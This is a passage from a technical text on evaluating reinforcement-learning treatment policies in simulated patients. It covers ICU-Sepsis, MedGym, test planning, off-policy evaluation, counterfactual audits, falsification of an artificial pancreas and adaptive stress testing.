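According to Pace and colleagues, Oberst and Sontag designed the rules to reflect physiology. A mortality of 10% in the simulator results from the probabilities they chose, so it can't be used to estimate mortality in a hospital.

### A table fitted to records: ICU-Sepsis

A third way to build a simulator is to estimate the effects of treatment from patient records. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) did this in *ICU-Sepsis*, using about 17,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and used a clustering algorithm to group similar patient conditions. The simulator has 716 states, including three that mark survival, death and the end of the course. It has 25 actions, each combining a fluid dose with a vasopressor dose.

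The simulator is a table of transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving from one state to another after a given action. Choudhary and colleagues estimated them by counting:

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}$$

$C(s,a)$ is the number of times clinicians took action $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times the patient moved next to state $s'$. If clinicians gave a certain dose 40 times in one state, and the patient moved to a particular next state 10 of those times, the probability of that move is 10/40, or 25%. The program draws the next state at random from these probabilities.

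Counting gives poor estimates for actions that clinicians rarely took. Choudhary and colleagues therefore use an action's counts only if clinicians took it more than 20 times in that state. If the policy chooses any other action, the simulator substitutes one of the more common actions at random. They did this partly to avoid inventing results for treatments with too little data, and partly so that the simulator would work with standard software.

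The substitution is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but it defeats a safety test. A policy might recommend the highest vasopressor dose for a patient with normal blood pressure. If clinicians almost never did that, the simulated patient receives an ordinary treatment instead and probably does fairly well, so the test records an ordinary outcome for a dangerous recommendation.

Choudhary and colleagues compared this version with one that accepts any action taken more than five times. The table shows the percentage of simulated patients who survive under each policy. In the original records, 77% of patients survived.

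| Minimum for using an action's own results | Random choice | Clinicians' estimated policy | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 uses | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| More than 5 uses | 74% | 77% | 96% |

With the stricter limit, choosing treatments at random does as well as following the clinicians. Choudhary and colleagues say this is because poor decisions are rare in the records and uncommon actions were removed. A clinician would consider almost every treatment left in the table reasonable.

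With the looser limit, the best policy reaches a survival rate of 96%, which Choudhary and colleagues consider unreasonably high. They suspect that it exploits rare actions that happened to be followed by good results. This is plausible. Suppose a dose makes 20% of patients worse. The chance that none of the first six patients gets worse is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, in which case the table would treat the dose as harmless. With 21 patients, the chance is below 1%. The table has 17,900 combinations of state and action, so a search for the best policy has many chances to find one that looks good by luck. When Choudhary and colleagues removed actions at random, results varied more in the version with the looser limit, which supports their explanation.

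Choudhary and colleagues publish a list of the actions that have enough data in each state of ICU-Sepsis. A tester can use it to count how often the policy chooses an action that is not on the list, and can report those decisions separately as cases the simulator could not test.

The table has other limits. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the simulator has no memory of the previous dose. It can record a sudden jump in vasopressor dose but cannot show the harm done by the jump itself. Choudhary and colleagues point out that policies trained on it may make many such jumps. The simulator also treats all patients in the same state alike, so a tester cannot follow one who is unusually sensitive to a drug. Simulated courses are also shorter than real ones, averaging 9.2 blocks under the clinicians' estimated policy compared with 13.3 in the records, a difference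 of about 16 hours.

Choudhary and colleagues warn against using ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions about medical practice. They built it to compare learning algorithms on a problem that resembles a real one, and it works well for that. The five algorithms they tested took between about 105,000 and 387,000 simulated courses to converge on a policy, and their final survival rates ranged from 79% to 86%.

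### Equations with a learned correction: MedGym

ICU-Sepsis moves patients forward in fixed steps, as do the benchmarks EpiCare and DTR-Bench. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, instead compute a patient's condition after any length of time. Their benchmark, the source of the graded blood-pressure penalties described earlier, combines physiological equations with a neural network:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f_{\text{equations}}(x,u)+f_{\text{network}}(x,u)$$

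Here $x$ is the patient's state and $u$ is the treatment. The equations roughly describe how the organs affect one another, and the network learns to correct the difference between that description and the patient's record. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 770 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Each model has about 50,000 parameters and is trained on a single patient's stay. To produce the next state, another network estimates the state's rate of change. The program then uses that rate to advance the state by the chosen time interval and adds random variation, which grows with the length of the interval.

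With a model for each patient, a tester can see whether a policy that works on average fails some individuals. In MedGym's second environment, which simulates acute hypotension, the target for mean arterial pressure is 65 to 80 mmHg. Wang and colleagues trained one policy for the whole population, with treatment decisions at fixed intervals, and tested it on ten patients held back from training. The average pressure was 78 mmHg, within the target, but pressure was below 65 mmHg about 47% of the time. Ten patients are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

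A simulator's equations determine much of what a test can find, so they are worth reading before using it. The sepsis environment tracks two measures of oxygen, bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble), consciousness, urine output and lactate, but not blood pressure. In its equations, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output, with no beneficial effect. The reward also falls as the vasopressor dose rises. A policy that withheld vasopressors from a patient in shock could therefore score well, unless the network had learned the benefit from that patient's record. This makes the environment poorly suited to testing for untreated low blood pressure, the first hazard in the AI Clinician study.

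In the sepsis environment's equations, giving more fluid always raises blood oxygen, although in real patients too much fluid can build up in the lungs. The hypotension environment includes this congestion, which lowers both oxygen and urine output. A tester could learn something about harm from excess fluid from the hypotension patients, but would have to rely on the learned correction to capture it in the sepsis patients.

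The correction may not be able to fill such gaps from a single course of treatment. Sicker patients also tend to receive more drugs, so a model fitted to records can wrongly attribute the effects of severe illness to the treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement with recorded courses does not validate the simulator's response to other treatments. They describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms and say it is not a validated digital twin, meaning a model that can predict how a real patient would respond.

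The sepsis environment also limits each dose to a fixed range before applying it. If a policy recommends more than the maximum, the simulated patient receives only the maximum. Testers should therefore check the policy's original recommendation against any safety conditions on doses.

The hypotension environment has another weakness, because Wang and colleagues built it from Health Gym's synthetic dataset. A generator trained on real patients' records produced artificial patients, and each simulator learned from one artificial patient. Errors can enter at every stage. For example, Kuo and colleagues found that the synthetic data exaggerated some correlations, including the link between low urine output and high creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble.

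The synthetic records also contain little information about treatment. Patients receive no vasopressor in 84% of the hours and under 250 mL of fluid, the lowest category, in 97%. The dataset puts each treatment into one of four categories, but Wang and colleagues let the policy choose any dose on a continuous scale. The effects of most doses therefore come from the equations and from interpolation by the network. A failure found in this environment may be worth investigating, but a low failure rate is weak evidence that the policy would rarely fail in real patients with hypotension.

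### Matching the simulator to the question

Testers should start from the failure they want to find when choosing or building simulated patients. A simulator can show that failure only if it lets the policy take the harmful action, computes the harm, and includes in the state the measurement that would reveal it.

| Question | Suitable choice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training code work on data that resemble hospital records? | Synthetic dataset, such as Health Gym | Cannot return the result of a new action |
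| Does an insulin policy give more doses before earlier ones have acted? | Physiological equations, such as UVA/Padova | Misses lows caused by anything outside the equations, such as exercise |
| Does the policy fail in patients with unusual insulin sensitivity or slow digestion? | Physiological equations with varied parameters | Covers only the differences that the parameters describe |
| Does the policy fail when it cannot see an important condition, such as diabetes? | Hand-written rules, such as the Oberst and Sontag simulator | Failure rates depend on probabilities the designers chose |
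| Does an evaluation method recover a policy's true value? | Hand-written rules or a table of probabilities | Accuracy may differ on real records |
| Can a learning algorithm improve on recorded practice using common treatments? | Table fitted to records, such as ICU-Sepsis | Replaces rare actions with common ones |
| Does a policy that works on average fail some individuals? | Models fitted to each patient, such as MedGym | Each model has seen only one course of treatment |
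| Is a dose that clinicians rarely gave dangerous? | Equations that include the way the dose causes harm | Depends on the equations holding at that dose |
| Does the policy cause a kind of harm that the simulator leaves out? | None of these | Requires evidence from real patients |

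## Running planned tests across patients, measurements and timing

Once testers have a suitable simulator, they need to decide which conditions to test. A policy that is safe for an average patient with an accurate sensor may fail when the patient is unusually sensitive to the drug, the sensor reads too high or a dose comes late. A test plan lists the factors to vary, the range of each, the number of runs and the policies to compare. Testers should write the plan before they see any results, for the same reason they define failure in advance.

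A plan for an insulin policy might include the following factors. The ranges are only examples.

| Factor | Example range | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin sensitivity | 20 to 60 mg/dL per unit | Differences between patients, and changes during illness |
| Starting glucose | 70 to 300 mg/dL | The patient's condition when the policy takes over |
| Sensor error | 30 mg/dL too low to 30 too high | Poor calibration or random noise |
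| Missed or late doses | Up to one dose in ten missed; delays of up to 30 minutes | Blocked lines, busy staff |
| Decision interval | 10 minutes to 2 hours | Irregular checks on the patient |

The test plan should base its error ranges on measurements, such as the sensor's published accuracy, and state how long each error lasts. A sensor that reads 30 too high all day pushes every dose in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out.

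### Why factors must vary together

The toy patient from the previous section has a glucose of 180 mg/dL, and the policy assumes a sensitivity of 40. The safety condition is that glucose never falls below 54 mg/dL.

| Sensitivity | Sensor reading | Dose (units) | Final glucose | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 180 | 1.5 | 120 | +66 |
| 60 | 180 | 1.5 | 90 | +36 |
| 40 | 210 | 2.25 | 90 | +36 |
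| 60 | 210 | 2.25 | 45 | −9 |

Each change alone lowers the final glucose by 30, but both together lower it by 75. A tester who changed one factor at a time would see two comfortable passes and might expect a combined drop of 60, which would still be a pass. The extra 15 arises because the sensor error adds 0.75 units to the dose, and each unit lowers glucose by 20 more in the more sensitive patient.

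The same happens with starting severity. The policy gives 3.5 units to a patient who starts at 260, who then ends at 120 if their sensitivity is 40, but at 50 if it is 60. Timing also matters. If the sensor still shows 180 after the first dose has taken effect, the policy gives another 1.5 units, which takes a patient with a sensitivity of 40 from 120 to 60, and one with a sensitivity of 60 from 90 to zero.

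Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. With five values per factor, five factors give 3,125 combinations and ten give almost 10 million. Testers therefore usually draw combinations at random, but random draws can miss a rare failure. If the toy patient starts at 180 and the tester draws sensitivity and sensor error uniformly from the ranges in the plan, only about 0.5% of draws fail, so 100 draws would have a 60% chance of finding no failure.

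Deliberately adding the extremes takes few extra tests, since five factors have only 32 combinations of highest and lowest values. One of these combinations immediately reveals the toy policy's flaw. More complicated policies can also fail in the middle of a range, which is one reason for the automated searches described in the next section.

Testers should report these deliberately extreme cases separately from the random draws, because extreme cases show only that a policy can fail. To estimate how often it fails, testers need to draw patients in realistic proportions.

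### Comparing policies on the same patients

A comparison should test every policy on the same simulated patients, using the same random numbers to generate meals, sensor errors and delays. Otherwise, one policy may look safer because it happened to get easier patients.

Suppose policy A fails in 50 of 1,000 patients and policy B fails in 40. If the policies were tested on separate groups, the standard error of the one-percentage-point difference would be about 0.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Testing both on the same patients would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points if B's 40 failures were all among A's 50. The tester could also examine the ten patients in whom only A failed.

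The program should tie each random number to a specific event, such as the sensor error at 10 a.m. If it takes the next number from a list instead, a policy that makes one extra decision will change the random events its patient experiences for the rest of the treatment.

### How many runs are enough

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

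$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A policy with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of 3,000-run tests. The limit is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 9.5% after 30. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

The runs have to be independent. A tester could run each of 30 patients 100 times with different meals and call this 3,000 runs. But if failure depends mainly on insulin sensitivity, the test has covered only 30 sensitivities, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 9.5%. Each patient group also needs enough runs. If 2% of 3,000 patients digest food unusually slowly, the test includes only 60 of them. If the policy fails for none of them, the test puts its failure rate for that group below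 about 5%.

The limit applies only to the population the simulator generates. If the tester had drawn sensitivities from 20 to 50 instead of 20 to 60, the toy patient starting at 180 would never have fallen below 67 mg/dL. The test could have run a million times without a failure, and patients with a sensitivity of 60 would still have been at risk.

### Decision intervals: the insulin trial

Staff check glucose and adjust insulin at irregular times, but developers often average the records over equal blocks of time before training a policy. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed used data that had been regrouped into time blocks.

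Averaging glucose readings over blocks of time can make the cause of a treatment decision look like its effect. Suppose a nurse sees a glucose of 250 mg/dL at 10:50 and raises the insulin rate at 11:00. With four-hour blocks, a common method pairs the insulin given between 8:00 and noon with the average glucose between 4:00 and 8:00, so that the policy never learns from readings taken after the decision. The reading of 250 then becomes part of the next state and looks like a result of the extra insulin. Frost and colleagues searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for high readings followed by a rate increase and low readings followed by a decrease. Averaging reversed the order in more than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks made the problem worse.

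To find out how much this harms the resulting policies, they then ran a trial on 30 patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, with 18 for training, 6 for checking progress during training and 6 for the final test. They changed the simulator so that each insulin rate lasted for a random time between 10 minutes and 2 hours.

A policy that had learned by trial and error in the simulator stood in for a clinician and generated 10 million steps of training data. Frost and colleagues chose a version that performed at 70–80% of the policy's best, to leave room for improvement. They made three more versions of these data and used each to train three algorithms: behavioural cloning, which imitates the stand-in, and two offline reinforcement learning methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination of data and algorithm, and ran each resulting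 policy 30 times on each test patient.

| Training data | Result on the test patients | Forecast by fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Both reinforcement learning methods clearly beat the stand-in | Fairly accurate |
| 10-minute steps | Modest improvement with implicit Q-learning only | Fairly accurate |
| 2-hour blocks | No improvement on the stand-in | 1.5 to 3 times too high |
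| 4-hour blocks | All worse than the stand-in, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times | 1.5 to 3 times too high |

The 10-minute version presented one rate held for an hour as six separate decisions, though it did not average anything. A policy trained on these data learns to choose doses as if it could correct them every ten minutes. At 0.4 units a minute, a patient receives 4 units in ten minutes but 48 units if the next decision comes two hours later.

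These policies also did worse than expected when they could actually decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that deciding more often gives a policy more chances to make an error that leads to an unfamiliar state, where the policy is likely to make further errors.

The forecasts for the 2-hour and 4-hour blocks were too high because fitted Q-evaluation used the same distorted data as the policies.

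The losses may be larger or smaller in hospitals. The final test had only six patients, and its random intervals did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas staff usually return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Testers can still easily act on the result by running a policy at the irregular intervals they expect in practice, even if its training data had regular ones.

### Checking off-policy evaluation in a simulator

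Off-policy evaluation can also be wrong when the data's timing is not distorted. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick tested five offline learning algorithms and five evaluation methods on simulations of fictional long-term illnesses. Each illness has several disease states with overlapping symptoms, and the policy observes only the symptoms. It chooses among 16 treatments, and the goal is to bring the patient into remission. An adverse event occurs when a symptom becomes extreme.

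Hargrave and colleagues generated eight such illnesses and simulated a randomised trial with 131,072 courses of treatment for each. They trained the algorithms on the trial data and ran each policy on 1,000 new courses. For comparison, they wrote a rule to represent standard care. The rule uses the average effectiveness of each treatment, but not the patient's current disease state, and it avoids treatments that would worsen an already severe symptom.

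Three of the five algorithms earned a higher average reward than standard care: conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and TD3+BC, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation. CQL did best. DQN, an older algorithm included as a baseline, earned more than IQL but caused more adverse events.

These results depended on a large amount of data. When Hargrave and colleagues gave the four best algorithms less data, DQN needed the fewest patients to beat standard care, at 2,048. The largest real trial of this type had 2,876 patients. With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than random treatment.

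They then used another 131,072 courses per illness to estimate each policy's value with the five evaluation methods. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in points of reward. AWAC and EDAC are the two algorithms that did not beat standard care.

| Evaluation method | AWAC | EDAC | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 4.3 | 32.7 | 81.0 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
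| Weighted version | 4.3 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision version | 4.4 | 35.6 | 112.8 | 38.3 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision version | 8.4 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| Regression model of rewards | 11.8 | 23.0 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 106.4 |

In one of the illnesses, the true average rewards were 79.4 for CQL, 76.5 for IQL and 71.3 for TD3+BC. Off-policy evaluation's smallest error for these three policies was larger than the 8.1-point gap between the best and worst of them. Its estimates were reasonable only for the policies that changed treatment least, AWAC and pure imitation, which mostly chose the same treatments as the trial.

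Hargrave and colleagues expect the methods to do even worse on real patients. They are probably right about the effect of sample size, because few medical datasets are as large as theirs. Their prediction is less certain in other respects, because they generated the illnesses at random and different settings might have been easier or harder to evaluate. They also did not test fitted Q-evaluation.

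In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) asked whether off-policy evaluation can at least rank policies correctly. They trained 96 policies for the Oberst and Sontag sepsis simulator, varying neural network size, learning rate and training length, and calculated each policy's true value from the simulator's known probabilities.

A rank correlation measured how well the estimated order of the policies matched their true order, where 1 means a perfect match. Fitted Q-evaluation scored 0.89, weighted importance weighting 0.74 and a model of the patient learned from the data 0.66. A "doubly robust" method that combines importance weighting with fitted Q-evaluation scored 0.64, although in theory it should have been better than either. The policy with the highest estimate was not always the best, but one of the five with the highest estimates usually came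 very close to the best.

Tang and Wiens worked under favourable conditions. They used 10,000 courses in which treatments were random, so the data included many examples of treatments that clinicians would rarely choose. They tended to select worse policies when the sample was smaller or when the data came from a near-optimal policy that seldom tried anything else. Ranking the policies correctly also doesn't show how often the top one fails. Fitted Q-evaluation can help choose a few policies to test in the simulator, but it cannot replace that testing.

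### Errors in measurements and in the disease model

A study from October 2026 followed much of the plan described at the start of this section. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, trained policies to time the use of abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment removes the cancer cells that respond to the drug and leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. Pausing treatment lets some of the sensitive cells recover and hold the resistant ones back. The simulator describes this competition with two equations:

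$$\frac{dS}{dt}=r_S S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=r_R R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right)$$

$S$ and $R$ are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, $r_S$ and $r_R$ are their growth rates, and $\kappa$ is the number of cells the body can support. Treatment ($u=1$) reduces the number of sensitive cells the body can support by $\lambda$, or 95%. The competition parameter $\alpha$ is 6, so one sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would.

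Every 28 days, the policy receives the patient's level of PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, relative to the level before treatment, but no measurement of either type of cell. It then chooses whether to give the drug for the next 28 days. The disease counts as having progressed once the tumour is 20% larger than at the start. As a safety rule, every policy must treat whenever measured PSA is at or above its starting level.

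Xie and colleagues compared the learned policies with continuous treatment, which is standard care, and with an existing rule that 17 patients had followed in a pilot trial. The rule pauses the drug when PSA falls below half its starting level and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting level. They tested every policy on 32 simulated patients fitted to real PSA records and on 1,000 more created by randomly varying the initial cell numbers of those 32. They used the same random numbers for every policy.

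This let them compare each simulated patient's result with the same patient's result under continuous treatment. They counted a patient as harmed if the disease progressed more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment. In the model as fitted, the existing rule increased the average time to progression from 15.8 to 29.6 months, but it harmed 28.4% of the 1,000 patients. A policy trained in the same model averaged 50.4 months and harmed 0.2%.

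Xie and colleagues then added errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings, based on the normal variation between two PSA tests in the same person. In other tests, they changed the growth rates and the strength of competition every month, choosing among 32 settings. They also trained one policy with PSA errors and another with changing settings. The table shows the average months to progression for the 1,000 patients, up to a maximum of 65.

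| Test condition | Continuous treatment | Existing rule | Trained without errors | Trained with PSA errors | Trained with changing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as fitted | 15.8 | 29.6 | 50.4 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| PSA errors | 15.8 | 16.5 | 33.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| Random setting each month | 16.1 | 19.0 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Harmful setting in about a quarter of months | 15.7 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 46.6 |
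| Harmful setting every month | 12.7 | 11.7 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 23.3 |

For the last two rows, a separate program learned to pick the settings that would harm patients most under each policy.

With errors in PSA measurements, the policy trained without errors harmed 14.4% of patients, up from 0.2%, while the policy trained with errors harmed 2.0%. One reason is that the errors can delay treatment. A tumour at 120% of its starting size has already progressed, but if PSA reads about 18% too low, the tumour appears to be at 98% and the safety rule does not require treatment.

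Training with changing settings made results worse by less than two months in the model as fitted, but gave the best results whenever the settings changed. The advantage also held for 32 settings not used in training. However, none of the conditions in the table combines PSA errors with changing settings. The toy patient shows that a policy can pass each test separately and still fail when both occur together.

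The results also depend on how Xie and colleagues defined progression, which included growth during a pause in treatment. If only growth during treatment counts, the existing rule averages 52.6 months and the learned policy 53.8. A rule that withholds the drug whenever permitted also averages 53.8. Most of the learned policy's advantage therefore comes from preventing growth during pauses, and clinicians would have to judge how much that matters.

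The 32 fitted patients are too few to rule out rare harm. The policy trained without errors harmed none of them in the model as fitted, but even if they were a random sample of all patients, the true rate of harm could be as high as 9%. In the most difficult condition, where the program chose a harmful setting every month, policies trained with changing settings on a broader artificial population harmed 8% to 17% of the fitted patients, compared with 79% for the existing rule.

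DTR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, applies similar variation to four simulated problems: chemotherapy, radiotherapy, diabetes and sepsis. It tests how well reinforcement learning algorithms perform with noisy measurements, missing data and differences in how patients respond to drugs. Noise and patient differences reduced performance by varying amounts, and some algorithms never reached a stable policy.

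### Changing recorded patients without simulating the outcome

A tester without a suitable simulator can change one measurement in a patient's record and see how the policy's recommendation changes. This can reveal an unreasonable response, but it cannot show what the recommended dose would do to the patient. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) introduces three such tests for sepsis policies, together called the Counterfactual Clinical Audit.

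Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as septic shock gets worse, but doctors withdraw vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care. Because the records don't say which patients these were, Ren and Liao were concerned that a policy might learn to reduce treatment for the sickest patients, which they call "toxic mimicry".

They compared two policies trained on MIMIC-III. One imitates clinicians and takes their earlier doses as input. The other, designed by Ren and Liao, takes only the patient's measurements as input and learns from both rewards and clinicians' doses. The imitating policy looked better on standard measures, predicting clinicians' doses more accurately and scoring 65.3 under fitted Q-evaluation, compared with 63.4 for the other policy.

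One test adds random noise to creatinine, which Ren and Liao chose because it should not affect the immediate response to low blood pressure. The imitator's doses changed 2.8 times as much as the other policy's, though both changes were small. A policy that gave everyone the same dose would pass this test perfectly, so the test is useful only alongside other tests.

A second test sets lactate to the same value throughout a patient's 24-hour record. Ren and Liao tried 15 values, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above, and left all other measurements unchanged. For each value $\ell$, they calculated the average intensity of treatment:

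$$\bar A(\ell)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(\tilde s^{(\ell)})\rVert_2\big]$$

Here $\tilde s^{(\ell)}$ is the record with the new lactate value, and the double bars combine the fluid and vasopressor doses into one number. As lactate rose, their own policy increased treatment by about 10%. The imitator reduced treatment by about 15%, then partly reversed this reduction at the highest lactate values.

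The third test changes several measurements together. It first lowers only blood pressure, then lowers it while raising heart rate and lactate, as in worsening shock. Ren and Liao's policy raised the vasopressor dose faster in the second case, but the imitator responded almost identically in both. On records from MIMIC-IV, a later database, the imitator gave less vasopressor when all three signs got worse than when only blood pressure fell, a difference that lowering blood pressure alone would not have revealed.

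The imitator's response to lactate deserves further investigation, but there is limited evidence that one design is safer than the other. Ren and Liao report the second and third tests for only one training run of each policy. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, so the later records are a weak test of how the policies would work elsewhere. Without labels for comfort care, Ren and Liao also cannot confirm that withdrawn treatment caused the imitator's behaviour.

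Some of the altered records may describe patients who could not exist, such as one with extremely high lactate and otherwise normal measurements. A strange recommendation for such a patient may not matter in practice. The lactate test also combines both treatments, so a rise in fluids could hide a fall in vasopressors. It checks only the direction of the change, so Ren and Liao's policy received a perfect score because treatment increased at every step. The test cannot show whether a total increase of 10% is enough for a patient in severe shock.

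## Searching for the cases in which the policy fails

Random tests are an expensive way to study rare failures. To estimate a failure rate $p$ with a relative standard error of $\varepsilon$, a tester needs roughly this many runs:

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 10% takes a million runs. They would produce about 100 failures, and a count that size typically varies by about 10 through chance. In the 2016 study described below, one simulated night took about 36 seconds to compute, so a million nights would have taken more than a year on the same equipment.

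Small tests can miss rare failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) reports that many learned insulin policies, including some with good average results, were prone to catastrophic failures in simulation, and that testing could miss these failures. Developers can instead use a search program that chooses new simulation runs based on the results of earlier ones.

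### Falsification

Falsification means looking for a case that proves a claim wrong. Here the claim is that the policy meets a safety condition for every patient and every disturbance within stated ranges. A disturbance is anything outside the policy's control that affects the course of treatment, such as a large meal, a sensor error or a late dose. The search looks for the combination with the lowest robustness score, which is negative when a course breaks the condition:

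$$\min_{x\in X}\ \rho(x)$$

Here $x$ lists the patient's parameters, the starting state and every disturbance, and $X$ is the set of permitted values. The program runs one course, calculates its score, changes some of the values and runs another. It mostly keeps changes that lower the score, and it stops when the score becomes negative or time runs out.

For the toy patient starting at 180 mg/dL, raising the sensitivity from 40 to 50 lowers the score from +66 to +51, and adding a sensor error of +15 lowers it further to +32. The policy passes all three runs, but because the score is falling, the program keeps going in the same direction and can reach the failure at a sensitivity of 60 and an error of +30.

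A search can get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though lower scores exist elsewhere. Simulated annealing can help by sometimes accepting a worse result early in the search to explore more widely. Even then, a search that finds no failures does not prove that the policy is safe. The upper limit of 3/n from the previous section assumes independent random runs, so it does not apply here.

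### The 2016 artificial-pancreas study

*Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System* (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) tested an overnight artificial pancreas, a device that combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that sets the dose. The software consisted of about 900 lines of hand-written rules and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. The test only needed to run the software and observe the results, so the same method would also work on a learned policy.

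The controller predicted the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It stopped the pump if the prediction was 80 mg/dL or lower, unless the pump had already been off for too long. It added insulin if the prediction was 150 mg/dL or higher. Otherwise it left the normal background rate unchanged.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues connected this software to equations for glucose and insulin of the kind used in the UVA/Padova simulator. Each dose changed the simulated patient's glucose, and the sensor's reading of that glucose determined the next dose. This closed loop let them test whether the controller caused dangerously low glucose, which the AI Clinician study could not do with recorded states.

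Each simulated night included dinner, a snack and the insulin that patients give themselves at mealtimes. The search could vary 127 inputs, about 120 of which were sensor errors, each between −20 and +20 mg/dL. The others set the time and size of the meals and of the mealtime dose, and the background insulin rate. The search did not vary the patient's physiology.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote down ten properties and looked for violations of each.

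| What the search looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal insulin resumes at a glucose of 70 or lower, although the pump could have stayed off | Found 5 times |
| Extra insulin at a glucose of 80 or lower | Not found in 750 runs; the closest case was at about 90 |
| Extra insulin, then a pump shutdown within 30 minutes | Found 4 times |
| Pump off for less than 70% of the time that glucose is low | Found 5 times |
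| Pump off at a glucose of 300 or higher | Found 5 times |
| Glucose of 180 or higher for more than 70% of the night | Found; about 95% in one case |
| Glucose of 300 or higher for more than 3 hours | Found |
| Low glucose with the controller on, but above 80 with it off | Found twice |
| Glucose above 300 with the controller on, but below 180 with it off | Not found in about 700 runs |
| Less than 70% as much time in the target range with the controller on as with it off | Found 8 times |

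The search found violations of eight properties, some more serious than others. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not consider extra insulin followed by a shutdown to be a safety violation, only a sign of how the rules interact. In the case with prolonged high glucose, the patient had taken too little insulin for a meal, and the controller did not add enough to correct this. The two nights on which glucose became low only with the controller on are more worrying, because the device made those patients worse off.

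Sensor error was the most important cause. In one case, the errors distorted the prediction, and the controller restarted insulin while the patient's glucose was still low. But the search could use any error within the range at every reading, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not know how likely the resulting patterns were. They called for likelihood scores, so that designers could decide which violations justified a change. They also warned that the equations were less accurate for low glucose, because they left out the body's defences against it.

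The study used S-TaLiRo, a tool that can minimise the robustness score in several ways, but drew inputs at random. Simulated annealing had done worse, possibly because there were so many inputs. The score still identified the worst violation of each property or, if there was none, the case that came closest to violating it. The study is therefore good evidence for testing precise conditions in a closed loop, but it does not show that a guided search beats random sampling.

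### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest score tends to produce extreme disturbances, many of which would almost never happen together. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and its use on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions.

The method treats the disturbances as the actions of a second agent, a program that learns to make the policy fail. For an insulin policy, it would work as follows:

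1. The tester writes down how likely each disturbance is, for example by giving a probability distribution for sensor errors.
2. At each step, the second agent chooses the disturbances, such as a sensor error and a delay. The policy under test, which doesn't change, then chooses its dose.
3. The simulator computes the patient's next state and gives the second agent a reward.
4. The second agent uses the rewards from many courses to learn which disturbances lead to failure.

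The goal is to find the sequence of disturbances $x_0,x_1,\dots$ with the highest probability among those that end in failure:

$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\ \prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the course ending in failure}$$

Lee and colleagues turn this goal into the following reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the course ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

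$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, which has to be large enough that any failure earns more than any pass, and $d$ measures how far the course was from failure, much like a positive robustness score. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning because the agent maximises total reward. Suppose one failure needs two moderate sensor errors, each with a 10% chance, and another needs a single large error with a 0.1% chance. The logarithms add up to −4.6 for the first failure and −6.9 for the second, so the agent earns more from the first.

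The agent gets the same bonus for every failure, so it is not rewarded more for finding a glucose of 20 mg/dL than one of 53. A tester who cares about severe lows should run a separate search with a lower glucose threshold.

### The likeliest failure of the toy patient

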